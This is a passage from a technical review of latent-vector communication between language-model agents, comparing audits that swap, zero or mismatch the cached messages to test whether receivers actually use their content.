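| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, GSM8K | Not reported | 1.1 | 80.3 | 79.2 |

In the most extreme case, Mistral-Nemo-12B, setting the messages to zero reduced accuracy from 79% to 1%, but replacing them with messages about other problems did not reduce it. The zeros seem to have disrupted the receiver, as Lowe and colleagues warned, so the drop doesn't show that the receiver relies on what the messages contain. With Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, zeros did not lower accuracy, while real messages lowered it by more than 7 points, whether or not they were about the problem being solved.

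Replacing the message with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's MedQA score by 14.7 points. The receiver scored about 3.7 points higher with no message than with zeros, so that part of the drop is damage from the zeros themselves. Having any real message accounts for another 10.6 points, and having the right one for only 0.4.

Much of the 10.6-point gain may not come from medical information in the messages, which seem to have helped largely by getting the receiver to finish with an answer in the expected format. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't find a choice in it, which happened in 554 of 2,500 answers without a message and 34 with matched messages. Among the remaining answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a message and 76% with one. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

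The two audits agree reasonably well where they overlap. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues' figures give a total effect of −1.60 points, made up of −3.12 from having any message and +1.52 from having the right one. The signs match Zhang and Emu's −6.17 and +5.17, and the +1.52 content effect was statistically significant. For Qwen3-8B, the larger audit found a content effect of 0.00, so it doesn't support the reversal to −2.29.

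### Different results for KVComm and Cache-to-Cache

Cheng and colleagues also ran the task with made-up names on two other systems. Both used Qwen3-8B as the receiver, and it answered at least 99% of questions correctly when the facts were in its prompt as text.

| System | Matched | Mismatched | Irrelevant facts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
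| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

KVComm transmits only some of the sender's layers, 11 of 36 in this test, chosen partly by how much attention they receive. Matched messages beat mismatched ones in every run, by 7 to 11 points, so the receiver used some of the message's content. But the benefit over irrelevant facts was only about a tenth of what LatentMAS achieved. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare other selections of layers, so we can't tell whether attention was a poor way to choose layers or 11 layers were too few.

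Cache-to-Cache translates the sender's cache for a different model. It showed no detectable transfer of the private facts, even though replacing its messages with zeros lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Someone who tried only zeros would again have concluded that the receiver uses the sender's facts.

However, this is a hard test for Cache-to-Cache. Fu and colleagues designed it for two models that process the same question, but here the sender's prompt contained facts that the receiver's didn't. Random strings may also be unlike the translator's training text, although a version with ordinary sentences gave a similar result. Most of Fu and colleagues' results are for a much smaller receiver. Cheng and colleagues claim only that they detected no transfer, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

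They tested one released configuration of Cache-to-Cache and one of KVComm, which they had to adapt to Qwen3-8B, so other versions might do better. They also used artificial private facts, and suggest a more realistic setting in which hospitals keep patient records to themselves and exchange compact caches to diagnose rare diseases.

### Changing one fact

In their artificial tasks, Gazzaev and colleagues changed a single fact instead of swapping whole messages. Their agents are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and repeatedly revise all of it instead of writing from left to right. While they work, the agents exchange messages of four vectors with 128 numbers each.

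In one task, a small model has to follow a chain of two to four facts split between two agents. Accuracy was 8.6% without messages, 72.9% with matched messages and 9.3% with mismatched ones. The researchers then changed one fact in the sender's prompt and left the receiver's prompt alone. The receiver's answer changed in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it became the answer the new fact implied.

In another task, one agent knows which of ten slots it needs a code for, and the other has the table of codes. A larger model, Dream-7B, got every answer right with matched messages and none with mismatched ones. When the researchers swapped an entry in the table, the answer changed to match every time. This swap is more informative than an ordinary mismatch because we know which fact the receiver responded to.

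The study also used QASC, a dataset of real science questions whose answers depend on two facts. Each agent had one fact, and both saw the question and its eight options. Dream-7B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly without messages, 80.8% with matched messages and 46.8% with mismatched ones.

Matched messages added 8.2 points and mismatched ones took away 25.8, so most of the 34-point difference between them comes from the harm done by mismatched messages. Gazzaev and colleagues always took the mismatched message from a question with a different correct answer, which probably makes it more misleading than a random one.

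We also don't know what the QASC messages contain. Training encouraged the sender's messages to preserve the label of the correct answer, so a message might only indicate an answer, such as option C, and contain no information about the supporting fact. The receiver would still be using the content, but we would learn less about whether the agents combine their evidence.

The timing of a message can matter as much as its content. Using a single exchange just before the answer, instead of four exchanges, raised accuracy on QASC from 80.8% to 87.8%. But it reduced accuracy on the table task to 10.8%, because the agent with the table has to learn which slot to look up before it can reply. In systems with several rounds, researchers therefore need to decide which round's messages to replace. Replacing only the last message could miss an earlier request that shaped it.

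### A receiver trained to respond to content

Interlat's receiver, unlike the models in LatentMAS, gets training in telling matched messages from mismatched ones. For each word of the correct response, Du and colleagues compare the receiver's predictions with the matched message H and with a message H̃ from a different task, and minimise

−(1/|S|) Σ JS(p(· | C, H), p(· | C, H̃))

where S is the set of words, C is the text so far and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The loss is lowest when the two messages lead to very different predictions. For roughly the first 2,000 training steps, the receiver treated matched and mismatched messages alike. Then it fairly suddenly began to distinguish them.

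This training seems to matter a great deal. Without it, the success rate on familiar types of household task fell from 70.5% to 58.8%, and Du and colleagues report that the receiver learned to ignore the message. With it, the three models they tested scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher with matched messages than with mismatched ones. The largest Qwen model's success rate was 70.5% with matched messages, 61.4% with mismatched ones and 62.1% with none. Mismatched messages lowered the rate by only 0.7 points compared with no message, so most of the gap between matched and mismatched messages comes from the matched ones helping.

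Du and colleagues call this "genuine utilization" of the latent information. The evidence supports that, but the mismatched messages came from different tasks, so the receiver may be using only broad information, such as whether the task is to heat or clean something. A stricter test would use messages about the same type of task with different objects.

One of Interlat's noise tests suggests the same. It replaced each message with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance, which destroys the order of the vectors and any finer structure. On unfamiliar tasks, the largest Qwen model succeeded 64.9% of the time with these vectors, 65.4% with real messages and 62.2% with no message. When the random vectors had a mean of zero instead, the rate was 61.9%. The average of a message may therefore contain much of what this receiver uses on such tasks, and Interlat's PCA map showed that these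 averages differ between types of task.

The results also don't carry over to other systems. A receiver that developers have rewarded for responding differently to mismatched messages will probably do so in a test.

### The case for transmitted content

Developers of these systems have reasons to think the gains come from the content of the messages. The most general reason is that a transformer generates text from its stored keys and values, so a copied cache should be as good as the text behind it. *Agent Primitives* (2026) starts from this assumption, and Zou and colleagues prove a version of it for LatentMAS. *KVMARK* (2026), which is about detecting cache tampering, also describes the transfer as preserving the sender's full hidden-state information and cites consistent accuracy gains over text.

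The private-facts test supports part of this, since it shows that the receiver can use detailed information from a copied cache. But on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, the Qwen3 models got little or no benefit from having the right cache.

Zou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced the cache with text but kept the latent reasoning, and accuracy fell. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that the replacement text was limited to the last 128 tokens. A version that reasoned and communicated entirely in text scored 92.3% on GSM8K, compared with 85.5% for the version with shortened text, so the drop may be due to the missing text rather than the use of text.

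It is also doubtful that the useful content is latent thoughts. LatentMAS normally passes on the sender's prompt as well, but one setting keeps only the vectors from the latent steps. With this setting, accuracy on the private facts fell to about 3.5% for both matched and mismatched messages. This suggests that the receiver had been reading the facts from the copied prompt. But only about 19% of its answers were readable with this setting, so the change may have disrupted the receiver in other ways too.

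Content could still matter more on harder tasks. Zhang and Emu's estimate for MATH-500 with the smaller model is 6.67 points, though it is very uncertain. Zou and colleagues report one of their larger gains, 5.1 points, on a programming benchmark with too few problems for Cheng and colleagues' design. Neither audit compares vectors with text, so their results don't affect the case for vector messages as a faster channel.

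### Finding out which content matters

A mismatched message differs from the matched one in everything that varies between cases, so the hospital can't find out which part of the content matters by shuffling the messages. Blocking attention has the same limitation.

Shuffling can also understate how much the scheduler relies on urgency. If 20% of patients are urgent, a random mismatched message has the same urgency as the patient's own in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases. Even a scheduler that relied only on urgency would then make the same booking for about two thirds of patients.

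Zhang and Emu describe a way to narrow down where the relevant content is. The researcher starts from a mismatched message, restores part of the matched one, such as a few layers, and measures how strongly the receiver favours the correct answer. If LD is the difference in log probability between the correct answer and an alternative, the share of the effect that the restored part recovers is

(LD_restored − LD_mismatched) / (LD_matched − LD_mismatched)

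If the value is −2 with the mismatched message, 2 with the matched one and 1 after restoring layers 10 to 20, the share is 3/4. The hospital would then know which layers to look at, but not what they contain.

To test whether the scheduler uses urgency, the hospital can reuse the contrast pairs it wrote for the probe. It runs the triage agent on the urgent and the routine version of a complaint, gives the scheduler each message in turn with the same patient name and calendar, and compares the bookings. It should do the same with pairs of equally urgent paraphrases, and repeat some runs with an identical message to see how much the bookings vary by chance.

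Suppose the urgent version leads to an earlier appointment in 40 of 100 pairs, a paraphrase does so in 5, and a repeated run does so in 3. The scheduler then uses urgency or something else that changed with it in most of the pairs, such as the length of the complaint.
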